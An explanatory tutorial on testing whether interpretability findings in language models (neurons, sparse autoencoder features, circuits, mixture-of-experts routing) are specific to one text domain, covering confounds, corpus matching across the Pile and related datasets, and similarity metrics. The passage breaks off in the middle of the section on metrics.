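# Testing whether internal structure in a language model is specific to one domain

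## What it means for an internal structure to be domain-specific

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make a prediction from its input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for regularities in these numbers, such as a group of units that respond to legal language or a pattern that differs between true and false statements. An internal structure is any regularity that someone claims to have found inside a model.

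Researchers find an internal structure using particular texts, so it may reflect those texts more than the model. To check, they compare the structure across domains, which are classes of text that share a subject, language or notation, such as general prose, text in several languages, mathematics, program code, law and medicine. A structure is *domain-specific* if it appears or works on only some of the domains tested. It is *domain-invariant* if it stays the same on all of them, within a stated margin.

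### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across the problem while studying whether single units of BERT, a language model from 2018, have meanings that a person can recognise. The usual method is to feed the model many sentences, pick a unit, and read the sentences that give it the highest values.

They did this with one unchanged BERT model and 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of English Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron.

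The top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so from that dataset alone it looks like a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as a stadium plan, an air battle or a record contract. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

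Neuron 221 was typical. Pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The team also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers. These yielded patterns 82% of the time, so they seemed about as meaningful as neurons.

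Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mostly by geometry. The four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The far end of almost any direction, inside one collection, will then hold a small clump of similar sentences. (Annotators also differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns.) The paper distinguishes three ways in which a concept can sit in the space:

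- A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever one starts.
- A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local* concept is just a cluster, with no direction at all.

All of these can produce ten convincing sentences. To look for real directions, the team sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. If the collections had nothing in common, multiplying the single-collection rates would give about 0.06%, so some global directions do seem to exist. The words with the most trends were mainly ones like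 "can", "is" and "that", rather than words specific to a field such as law or medicine.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the choice of dataset matters but also blame the habit of looking only at the strongest activations. In their example, a neuron that responds to pets is shown pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit those three pictures, so recall, the score for this kind of check, is a perfect 1 for both labels. Telling the labels apart requires also looking at the pictures on which the neuron is inactive. Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either, includes those pictures and gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". When they doubled the number of inputs labelled as matching each correct explanation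 by adding random inputs, recall did not drop for any neuron, while Jaccard similarity dropped for 99.8% of them.

They are right about recall, though they state its role in the BERT illusion as a belief, not a result. Recall also cannot fully explain the illusion. Suppose neuron 221 had activated on every Quora question about a song and on no other question. Its Jaccard similarity on Quora would be perfect, but the Quora data still would not have predicted that it activates on dated events in Wikipedia. A researcher therefore needs to check both weak activations and a second dataset. Even then, the evidence is correlational and does not show what the unit causes, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out for top-ranked examples.

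### The parts inside a model

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model updates step by step.

The updates happen in *layers*, stacked one on another. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer (numbered $\ell$) as two additions:

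$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running sum $h$ is the *residual stream*.

*Attention*, the Attn term, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give other tokens and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to that token's representation.

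The *feed-forward block* (the MLP term) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length.

An *activation* is a number that a unit inside the model produces while the model processes a token. An *activation pattern* records which units are active on a set of texts, and how often and how strongly they are active.

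*Neurons*, in the strict sense, are the entries of that longer list in the feed-forward block, whereas BERT's 768 positions are coordinates of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues note that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron of a feed-forward block separately, which gives some reason to treat a single neuron as a unit, but nothing comparable singles out a coordinate of the residual stream. This difference is consistent with the finding that random directions did as well as "neurons" in BERT, and it is a reason to test feed-forward neurons separately before applying that result to them. Many feed-forward neurons are also hard to interpret because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 generated explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The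 explanations matched the behaviour of just over 1,000 neurons well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called *experts*. A small *router* scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. It takes an experiment to find out whether the experts specialize by subject matter, as their name suggests.

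A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. The dictionary depends on the texts that produced the activations, so an SAE trained on one dataset may work poorly on another.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the language of a sentence, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

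A *circuit* is a small set of model parts, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task by itself. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences, so it predicts C after A B C A B. One attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the earlier B. A circuit usually explains only part of the behaviour, typically 60–80% according to Barez and colleagues.

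### Where domain dependence comes from

In an invented example, a researcher ranks passages from court opinions by one neuron's activation. The top passages all announce what a court decided, so she calls it the legal neuron. She then runs the model on samples from six domains and finds the neuron active on 8% of tokens in the court opinions and on fewer than 1% in each of the other domains. Do these results show that the neuron is specific to law?

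A neuron may be specific to law because of the model's training data. If the model trained on millions of court opinions, a neuron for the phrases courts use to announce decisions would have helped it predict them. It is then fair to call the neuron domain-specific, and the specificity is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A similar model whose training data contained no law would probably have no such neuron.

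It may also lie in the *discovery data*, the texts on which someone found a structure or fitted an analysis tool. Perhaps all her opinions come from one court, which marks every paragraph with the sign ¶, and the neuron responds to that sign. She picked this neuron out of many thousands because it stood out on this collection, so she could easily have picked one that responds to a quirk of the collection. The other five samples contain hardly any ¶ signs, and the neuron barely activates on them. It would activate just as little on contracts, statutes and the opinions of other courts.

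The contrast may instead come from the texts she chose for the test. The neuron may respond to reported speech in long formal sentences, which is common in court opinions. Her general sample consists of forum posts and her medical sample of drug labels, and both seldom report what someone else said. In that case, including newspaper articles or parliamentary debates in the general sample would shrink or eliminate the contrast.

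She would see the same 8% and "fewer than 1%" in every case. Testing legal texts from other places would reveal whether the neuron responds to the ¶ sign, and a better general sample would reveal whether it responds to reported speech. Neither test can show that training on law produced the neuron. To show that, she needs to know what the model was trained on or, better, compare models with different training data. The BERT experiment used one fixed model, so its training data cannot explain why the meaning changed between collections.

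*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) only means "unlike some reference set", so the term is useful only if the writer names that set. For example, a contract may be OOD relative to the researcher's discovery data but ordinary relative to the model's training data.

Test texts can even shift a score when the model and the measuring tool both stay the same. A worked example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes this exact. Let two independent properties of a text, $A$ and $B$, each be present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0), and let the model store both in a single number, $h = A - B$. A decoder reads a positive $h$ as $A$ and a negative $h$ as $B$. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel. The share of each property's variance that it recovers is

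$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$R^2$ is 0.99 in a domain where each property appears 1% of the time and 0.57 in a domain where each appears 30% of the time. A researcher who saw the score drop this much between general and legal text might well report a domain-specific structure, although only the frequencies have changed. A linear probe can never score above 0.5 here, so a low probe score does not prove that the information is missing.

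### Activity, role and importance

"The structure is the same in both domains" can mean at least three things.

The claim that two domains share structure can mean that the same units are active in both, for example on legal and on medical text. This is the easiest version to test but also the weakest, because a unit can be active in both domains and have a different effect in each. A neuron might be active on the word "consideration" both in a contract, where it means the thing of value each side gives, and in a thank-you letter. Its activity might make words like "payment" more likely in the contract and words like "kindness" more likely in the letter.

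A claim about role is stronger than one about activity, because it requires the units both to respond to the same thing and to have the same effect on the output. Oikarinen and colleagues treat explaining which inputs activate a unit and explaining how its activation affects the output as separate problems, and their metrics address only the first. Different units can also play the same role. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One SAE feature is active on words that begin with S, but not on the token "short", where a separate feature for "short" is active. Switching off the "short" feature cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (a logit is a raw score, before conversion to a probability), while no other feature shifted it by as much as half a logit. Comparing only which units are active would show a difference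 here, even though the model handles the first letter in both cases.

Then there is importance: whether the output depends on the units equally in both domains. To measure it, researchers use *ablation*, which means switching off a part of the model to see what its absence changes. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues define is the fraction of performance that goes missing:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance with the units ablated}}{\text{average performance of the intact model}}$$

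If ablating a group of neurons lowers accuracy on legal questions from 80% to 60%, the group's necessity for law, measured as the fraction of accuracy lost, is 0.25. If accuracy on medical questions falls from 70% to 68%, its necessity for medicine is about 0.03. The group could be equally active in both domains and still be roughly nine times as necessary for law. A low score can be misleading, though, because models often have several routes to the same output, and another route can take over when neurons the model normally uses are ablated.

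Shi and colleagues distinguish six finer levels of claim, from "some decoder can read this from the activations" to "this account predicts behaviour that nobody fitted it to". They warn that a claim at one level does not imply a claim at another. Activity, role and importance do not imply one another either, so calling a structure "domain-specific" is incomplete without specifying which of these differs between the domains.

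### The test, step by step

1. State the claim. Name the units, the domains, and whether the claim concerns activity, role or importance. Fix the margin, the largest difference that will still count as "the same", before seeing any results.
2. Choose the texts. They should differ in domain and in as little else as possible, and none should come from the discovery data. Oikarinen and colleagues ask for the same separation between the data that generate an explanation and the data that evaluate it.
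3. Record the activations on every token, including the weak ones. A list of top sentences is not enough, as the pet neuron shows.
4. Compare the activation patterns of the domains with a measure chosen to fit the claim. Jaccard similarity suits a question about which units are active; a question about how strongly they are active needs something else.
5. Set baselines. Two samples of the same domain will also differ, through sampling alone, and the size of that difference is the *noise floor*. Random units or directions show how much apparent structure comes free of charge, which in BERT was nearly all of it. Barez and colleagues count missing baselines among the standing faults of the field.
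6. Intervene. Ablate the units and measure the change in output on each domain, with random units of the same number for comparison. No amount of recording can replace this step if the claim concerns importance.
7. Judge the differences against both the noise floor and the margin. A difference clearly beyond both makes the structure domain-specific in the respect tested. If all the differences lie within the margin, and the noise floor is smaller than the margin, the structure is domain-invariant on these domains, which says nothing yet about others. And if the noise floor is larger than the margin, a small difference settles nothing, and the researcher needs more text.

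## Choosing and matching the test texts

Texts from different domains usually differ in more than their domain. Court opinions run longer than web pages, research articles contain leftover formatting, and collections of mathematics problems repeat the same sentence patterns. Any of these differences can change a model's activations, so a researcher needs to know what each collection contains before interpreting a difference in activations between two collections.

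The Pile, a training corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, covers all six domains. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report the document lengths and token rates below. The last column is the product of the two.

| Domain | Subset of the Pile | Mean document (KiB) | Tokens per byte | Mean document (tokens, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Pile-CC | 4.33 | 0.23 | 1,000 |
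| Multilingual | EuroParl | 68.87 | 0.39 | 27,400 |
| Mathematics | DM Mathematics | 8.00 | 0.81 | 6,700 |
| Code | GitHub | 5.25 | 0.44 | 2,400 |
| Law | FreeLaw | 15.06 | 0.26 | 4,000 |
| Medicine | PubMed Central | 30.55 | 0.31 | 9,700 |
| Medicine | PubMed Abstracts | 1.30 | 0.22 | 290 |

A byte is roughly one letter of English. The token rates come from GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for that model. It was trained on English web pages, so it uses fewer tokens per byte for similar text than for text full of symbols or foreign words.

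Copyright complaints have since led to takedowns of the Pile. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a possible replacement from eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It includes text similar to the general, code, legal and medical subsets in the table. It cannot replace EuroParl, because they filtered out non-English text. For mathematics, it has research papers but no generated exercises like those in DM Mathematics.

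### The six domains and their traps

Researchers compare the other domains with general text, so the make-up of the general text affects every result. Pile-CC consists of English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. EleutherAI favoured pages that resembled those Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Gao and colleagues found politics, education, sports and entertainment among its topics, but hardly any programming, logic, physics or law, which makes it a good baseline. The Common Pile's web pages all carry Creative Commons licences, and Kandpal and colleagues note that the corpus has little from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies or sports. A general sample from it may therefore be more formal than the web as a whole, which could shrink the contrast with law or medicine.

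Switching to text in other languages changes vocabulary, syntax and sometimes script. EuroParl contains the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, from 1996 to 2012. Most of these languages use the Latin alphabet, and the speeches are formal and mostly about legislation. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) includes the English part in its corpus of legal text. Comparing EuroParl with Pile-CC therefore changes language, subject and register (the level of formality) at once. For a wider range of languages, Kandpal and colleagues point to Common Corpus, a collection about as large as their own.

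Mathematical text differs mainly in its notation. DM Mathematics is a set of program-generated exercises in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, number theory and probability. EleutherAI cut it into 8 KiB chunks, each containing a single type of exercise, so a passage repeats one pattern dozens of times. A circuit that continues repeated sequences would be active on such text whatever its subject. Research papers from arXiv, a preprint server, are a useful second source because they embed formulas in prose. arXiv also covers physics and computer science, so a researcher has to select the mathematics papers.

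Code replaces most, but not all, English grammar with the grammar of a programming language. For the GitHub subset, EleutherAI took repositories with more than 100 stars and extracted every text file up to 100 kB, including instructions and configuration files. Source files also contain English comments, and many open with a licence notice in legal English. The Common Pile takes its code from the newer Stack V2, but Kandpal and colleagues kept only educational, well-documented files. These files probably contain even more English.

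FreeLaw holds opinions from US federal and state courts, so it represents one country and one genre. The Common Pile has the same kind of text, from CourtListener (also the source of FreeLaw) and the Caselaw Access Project. Pile of Law has a broader range of 35 sources, including contracts, statutes, regulations and hearings, but most of its sources are American.

PubMed Central contains biomedical research articles, which are very different from patient notes or drug labels. The Pile's version also has leftover markup, such as section identifiers in curly brackets. PubMed Abstracts excludes articles already in PubMed Central, so the two do not overlap. The gap between their token rates (0.31 for PubMed Central and 0.22 for PubMed Abstracts) is almost three times the gap between FreeLaw, which is legal text, and Pile-CC, which is general web text. Token rate is a crude measure of difference,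 and markup, references and tables probably explain much of the gap between the two medical sources.

### Language, notation and subject

The six domains differ in more than one way, so a researcher cannot put the differences between them on one scale. Multilingual text changes the language, mathematics and code change the notation, and law and medicine change the subject but stay in English.

Suppose half of the active neurons change between English and Greek, but only a tenth change between contracts and drug labels. Much of this gap may come from the tokens alone, because English and Greek passages share almost no tokens, whereas a contract and a drug label share "the", "of" and most of their grammar. So the gap alone doesn't show that the model separates languages more sharply than subjects.

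Notation causes a similar problem. A neuron that is active only on DM Mathematics and GitHub may be responding to digits or brackets. Tables of football results would help test this, since they are full of digits but contain neither mathematics nor code.

An average over multilingual text can also hide differences between languages. A neuron active on 5% of tokens in an even mix of 20 languages might be active on 5% of the tokens in each language, or on every Finnish token and no others. The results should therefore include a separate number for each language.

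### What the model has already seen

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the Pile. Every subset in the table above is therefore in-distribution for these models. FreeLaw would still be out-of-distribution for an SAE fitted only on web pages. If that SAE worked badly on court opinions, the researcher could not attribute the result to the model's lack of exposure to law.

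A text can also be unseen without being OOD. EleutherAI set aside 0.1% of the Pile for validation and another 0.1% for testing, so these documents come from the same sources as the training set. Some may also be nearly identical to training documents, because EleutherAI removed exact copies of held-out documents from the training set but did not remove near-duplicates across the whole corpus.

A published training mix is the best evidence of what a model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues released one for their two Comma models, including how often training repeated each source. Few developers of large models publish this much. Even with a complete list of sources, we can't be sure that a text was absent from training, because a web crawl may contain, for example, a court opinion that someone copied onto a law firm's blog.

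For other models, a researcher can use texts published after the training cut-off. The model cannot have trained on them if the developer has stated the date correctly. But a new court opinion quotes old statutes and precedents word for word, and the rest of it reads much like earlier opinions. All six samples should also come from the same period, because otherwise date and domain will change together.

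The model's own loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, is another clue. Loss per token is misleading here because token rates differ so much, so Gao and colleagues convert it to bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L_T}{L_B}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token in natural-log units, $L_T$ is the length of the text in tokens, and $L_B$ is its length in bytes. A model trained on the Pile scored 1.52 bits per byte on DM Mathematics and 1.00 on Pile-CC, so mathematics was harder to predict per byte. The same scores expressed as loss per token are roughly 1.3 and 3.0, which would make mathematics look much easier.

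A high bits-per-byte score can still mean either that the text is unfamiliar or that it is hard for any model. The Pile-trained model had seen DM Mathematics in training, yet it scored worse on that text than an otherwise identical model trained on CC-100, a filtered web corpus, scored on FreeLaw (1.02). No collection of court opinions like FreeLaw had been added to the second model's training data.

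To separate the two, Gao and colleagues bring in a second model that has trained on the domain, and measure both models against ordinary web text. With $L$ in bits per byte, their comparison has this form:

$$\Delta = \left(L^{\text{tested}}_{\text{domain}} - L^{\text{tested}}_{\text{web}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{domain}} - L^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{web}}\right)$$

They used it on GPT-3, but their published scores also allow the calculation for the CC-100 model. With Pile-CC as the web text, FreeLaw gives

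$$\Delta = (1.022 - 1.087) - (0.698 - 0.999) \approx 0.24$$

and GitHub gives about 1.0. The CC-100 model's raw score on FreeLaw is slightly better than its score on Pile-CC, which would suggest that it knows legal text well. The positive $\Delta$ shows that training on the Pile helped more with court opinions than with web pages, so the CC-100 model was probably less familiar with them. The size of the effect depends on the reference, though. With OpenWebText2, the Pile's other web collection, the figure for FreeLaw falls to about 0.10. Gao and colleagues themselves call the measure only a proxy for similarity, and some of their results for GPT-3 puzzled them.

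### Matching the samples

Researchers can use natural text or put every domain into the same task format, such as multiple-choice questions. A shared format removes many differences in layout, but it also fills every prompt with the same instructions, and how a model processes an exam question may be a poor guide to how it processes a contract. I don't expect either to be enough on its own, so natural text should supply the main result, with the shared format as a check.

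Researchers can also match natural texts by format. *Organize the Web* (2025) presents WebOrganizer, a tool that labels web pages separately by topic and by format. With these labels, researchers can choose legal, medical and general pages that share a format.

The samples should contain equal numbers of tokens, because a model produces activations for each token. Equal numbers of bytes would give DM Mathematics more than three times as many tokens as Pile-CC. Each sample should also come from many documents. If 200,000 legal tokens come from 20 long opinions, a few judges or cases can dominate the sample, which is much less likely with 400 opinions.

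Passages should also have equal length. Gao and colleagues found that loss falls with a token's position in the input, since later tokens have more context. A passage length of 512 tokens would exclude the average PubMed abstract, which has about 290. Joining two unrelated abstracts would make a long enough passage, but its topic would change in the middle, unlike passages from the other domains.

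Each domain needs at least two independent sources, so that researchers don't mistake a quirk of one collection or genre for a property of the domain. FreeLaw and CourtListener are not independent, because one comes from the other. PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts are only slightly more independent, because both contain research prose.

When the domain is a language, translated pairs keep the content the same. The English and Finnish versions of a EuroParl speech share their speaker, subject and occasion, so a difference between them mostly reflects language. Comparing the English speeches with Pile-CC shows how much parliamentary debate contributes. Translations often differ slightly from original writing, so the sample should include speeches first given in each language. Identifying these requires the original EuroParl files, because EleutherAI removed the tag that records the speaker's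 language.

Researchers can also match test texts on style. Pile of Law includes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice in plain English. Court opinions differ from these posts in register but are also about law, while forum posts about gardening have a similar register but a different subject. Henderson and colleagues added labels such as "Title:" and "Question:" to every post, which could skew the comparison, so the researcher has to remove them first.

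### Which tokens to record

Most current language models use *causal* attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token's activations therefore cannot reflect the domain of the text that follows.

Extremely large activations on the first token can distort an average. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds them in nearly all the models tested, whatever the first word is, and attributes them to the first token attending only to itself. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) puts them at hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens. Suppose the first token has size 1,000 and every other token has size 1. The average is then about 3.0 over a passage of 512 tokens and 8.8 over a passage of 128, so a domain with the shorter passages would look about three times as active just because of their length.

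Leaving out the first position removes the spike there, but full stops and newlines can produce similar spikes, and code has many newlines. It is worth calculating the results both with and without these tokens.

Researchers often use the last token because it can draw on the whole prompt. In a fixed template, though, that token may be the same in every domain, such as the colon in "Answer:", which can make domains look more alike than they are. If each domain has its own template, the different endings can make the domains look more distinct. Research on expert routing has the same problem. Recording every token, with its position and identity, avoids relying on one ending and lets researchers compare the same word across domains.

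A study should report results for prompt tokens and generated tokens separately. A model's answers to legal and medical questions may share a conversational style that court judgments and research articles lack, so the model's internal patterns may differ between the two kinds of tokens.

### Changing the prompt and the source

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether signs of domain persist when prompt style and source change. They gave four small generative models questions about mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. At each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in the last prompt token's *hidden state*, its vector in the residual stream. This gives each question a trace with one value per layer.

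The traces clustered by domain for questions from both MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and more specialised datasets. The clusters were much harder to tell apart in Llama2-7B than in the other models.

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used 12 sources, four each for mathematics, medicine and law, with various prompt templates. In Phi-3-mini, which has 32 layers, the traces within a domain varied up to about layer 16, especially for law, and then settled. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers maintain a representation of the domain that prompt style barely affects.

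They judged this from plots, without a figure for how much sources varied compared with domains. Templates changed along with sources. For example, one mathematics dataset used "Q:" and "A:", while another asked for the answer in a box. This matters less for the deeper layers, where the traces agreed even though both source and template had changed. In the early layers, we can't tell whether the source or the template caused the variation.

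A bigger weakness is that a standard deviation does not depend on which units are active, so two domains can have identical traces even when entirely different units are active in each. The traces for mathematics and medicine overlapped in several models, which Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute to structured, logical reasoning in both subjects. The overlap does not show that the two subjects share any units, and it might have a simpler explanation, such as numbers in the questions.

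In their other experiment, they trained a classifier on the full hidden states from 4,000 MMLU questions to recognise the domain, then used it to send new questions to a mathematical, a medical or the original version of Phi-3-mini. Average accuracy was 39.5%, up from 35.2% when every question went to the version chosen for its domain. Much of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 40% to 56%.

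This result is closer to a failure of domain recognition than a success. If the classifier had labelled every GSM8K question as mathematics, they would all have gone to the mathematical version, and accuracy would have stayed at 40%. Accuracy rose by 16 points, so the classifier must have sent at least 16% of the questions elsewhere. It had learned "mathematics" from one source and failed to recognise many problems from another, and these mistakes happened to raise accuracy. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues caution that their clusters might not generalise to other datasets with the same domain label.

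### A specimen test set

The test set below uses two sources per domain. Each source supplies 400 passages of 512 tokens, at most one per document, so each domain has 409,600 tokens. A unit that is active on one token in a thousand would be active about 410 times in each domain. Each multilingual source supplies 80 passages in each of five languages.

Each control differs as little as possible from one of the main samples and needs another 200 passages, or 102,400 tokens. For a model trained on the Pile, passages from the Pile's subsets should come from the held-out documents.

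| Domain | First source | Second source | Matched control | Tokens, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Web pages, Common Pile | News articles, Common Pile | None | 409,600 |
| Multilingual | EuroParl, five languages | Common Corpus, same languages, no parliamentary records | English versions of the same EuroParl speeches | 409,600 |
| Mathematics | DM Mathematics | Mathematics papers from arXiv, Common Pile | DM Mathematics problems with numbers and symbols written as words | 409,600 |
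| Code | Source files from the Stack V2, Common Pile | Code from long Stack Exchange answers, Common Pile | The same source files without comments or licence notices | 409,600 |
| Law | US court opinions, Common Pile | Commercial contracts, Pile of Law | Legal-advice forum posts without the added labels, Pile of Law | 409,600 |
| Medicine | PubMed Central articles, Common Pile | Health pages from the web, chosen by topic label | Research articles on non-medical subjects, Common Pile | 409,600 |
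| Total | | | | 2,457,600 |

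## Recording activations and measuring how alike they are

The specimen test set holds 4,800 passages of 512 tokens each. To record activations, a researcher runs every passage through the model without changing its weights and stores the results by layer and token. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 feed-forward neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, one of Meta's smaller models. Storing one number per neuron and token, at two bytes each, would take about 1.7 terabytes. Storing only a count of active tokens for each neuron in each passage reduces this to about 3.4 gigabytes. The passages stay separate, so the researcher can still split a domain in half later and measure how much the halves differ.

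The researcher also has to decide where to read a neuron and what counts as active. In LLaMA-2 and many later models, the feed-forward block computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them:

$$h = \mathrm{act}(xW_1)\otimes xW_3$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W_1$ and $W_3$ are weight matrices, and act is the nonlinear function. Tang and colleagues call a neuron active if the first factor is above zero. But SiLU, the usual nonlinear function in these models, turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, not zeros, so an "inactive" neuron can still affect the result. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods based on counting positive values lose much of their effectiveness when they use the product $h$ instead. A study should therefore state whether it recorded the first factor or the product.

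In a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher stores which experts the router chose for each token and how much weight each one got.

### What each summary throws away

Comparing domains usually means reducing each unit's activations to one number per domain, and the choice of number can determine the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on each of ten legal tokens, while on ten medical tokens it is 10 once and 0 nine times. Its mean activation is 1 in both domains, but its maximum is ten times higher on the medical tokens.

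- Its *mean* is 1 in both domains.
- Its *firing frequency*, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 100% in law and 10% in medicine.
- Its *maximum* is 1 in law and 10 in medicine.

So the same twenty numbers could make this a neutral neuron, a legal one or a medical one. Firing frequency discards strength. The mean keeps strength but mixes it with frequency, and positive and negative values can cancel. The maximum depends on a single token, and it tends to grow with the size of the sample. (Lists of top-ranked sentences, which misled researchers about BERT, have the same weakness.)

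*Top-k membership* records only whether a unit is among the $k$ most active in a domain. With $k = 100$, a neuron that ranks 100th in law and 101st in medicine counts as a difference, but one that ranks 1st in law and 100th in medicine does not.

Tang and colleagues compared two of these summaries, firing frequency and mean activation. They used each to pick out neurons for each language, then switched those neurons off. Switching off the neurons chosen by frequency mostly affected the language they were chosen for. Neurons chosen by mean activation affected other languages more; for example, switching off "Indonesian" neurons also harmed Spanish. This favours frequency for telling languages apart, but the same may not be true for subjects, where a neuron could be active in both law and medicine but much more strongly in one.

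### Eight experts and two domains

Suppose a layer has eight experts and its router sends each token to one of them. In domain A, experts 1 and 2 each receive 40% of the tokens, and the other six receive about 3.3% each. In domain B, the shares might be the same, or experts 3 and 4 might be the two that receive 40% each.

**Jaccard similarity** compares the sets of top units, $S_A$ and $S_B$:

$$J = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

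With $k = 2$, the score is 1 if the profiles match and 0 if B favours the other two experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) uses it this way to measure how much domains share experts. The score's weakness is that it depends on the choice of $k$. With $k = 4$, the last two places in each set go to whichever of the six equally used experts rank highest in the sample by chance. If B favours experts 3 and 4, the score could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is safer to set $k$ where usage drops sharply, or to report the score for several values of $k$.

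**Rank correlation** avoids the cut by using the order of all the units. Without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s ranks in the two domains and $n$ is the number of units. It runs from −1 to 1. If B favours experts 3 and 4, it is −0.33 (with the usual correction for ties). Its weakness is that a swap between two barely used units counts as much as a swap at the top. Suppose both domains favour experts 1 and 2, but tiny differences put the other six in opposite orders. Then $\rho$ is only 0.17, although the two profiles are almost identical.

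**Cosine similarity** treats each domain's mean profile as a vector, here $a$ and $b$, and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity gives most weight to the most active units, so tiny differences among the others hardly matter. If B favours experts 3 and 4, the cosine is 0.18. Cosine similarity works less well on the residual stream, where all token vectors tend to share a large component that raises the cosine for any two texts.

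Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this also makes the score depend on length. They model each token's vector as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves $\mu$ in place, so the averages of two longer texts point in more similar directions. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

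$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/m)(1+r/n)}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each coordinate. With the values from their simulation, $r$ is about 41. Two texts of 100 tokens then have a cosine of 0.71, and two texts of 512 tokens have a cosine of 0.93, even though there is no content in either pair. Tokens in a real passage are not independent of one another, so these exact figures would not carry over.

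The effect appears in real models. Mitra and Kumar used solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go to measure, in four code models, how much closer each language was to Python than to the others. The ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation. In Mistral-7B, it explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German.

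Using passages of equal length removes this problem, but not the shared component. Subtracting an average vector helps, but the average should come from text outside the domains being compared. If a researcher subtracts the two domains' joint average instead, the cosine between their vectors is always −1, however similar the domains are.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares two usage distributions, meaning lists of shares that add up to 1. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference $Q$:

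$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_e}$$

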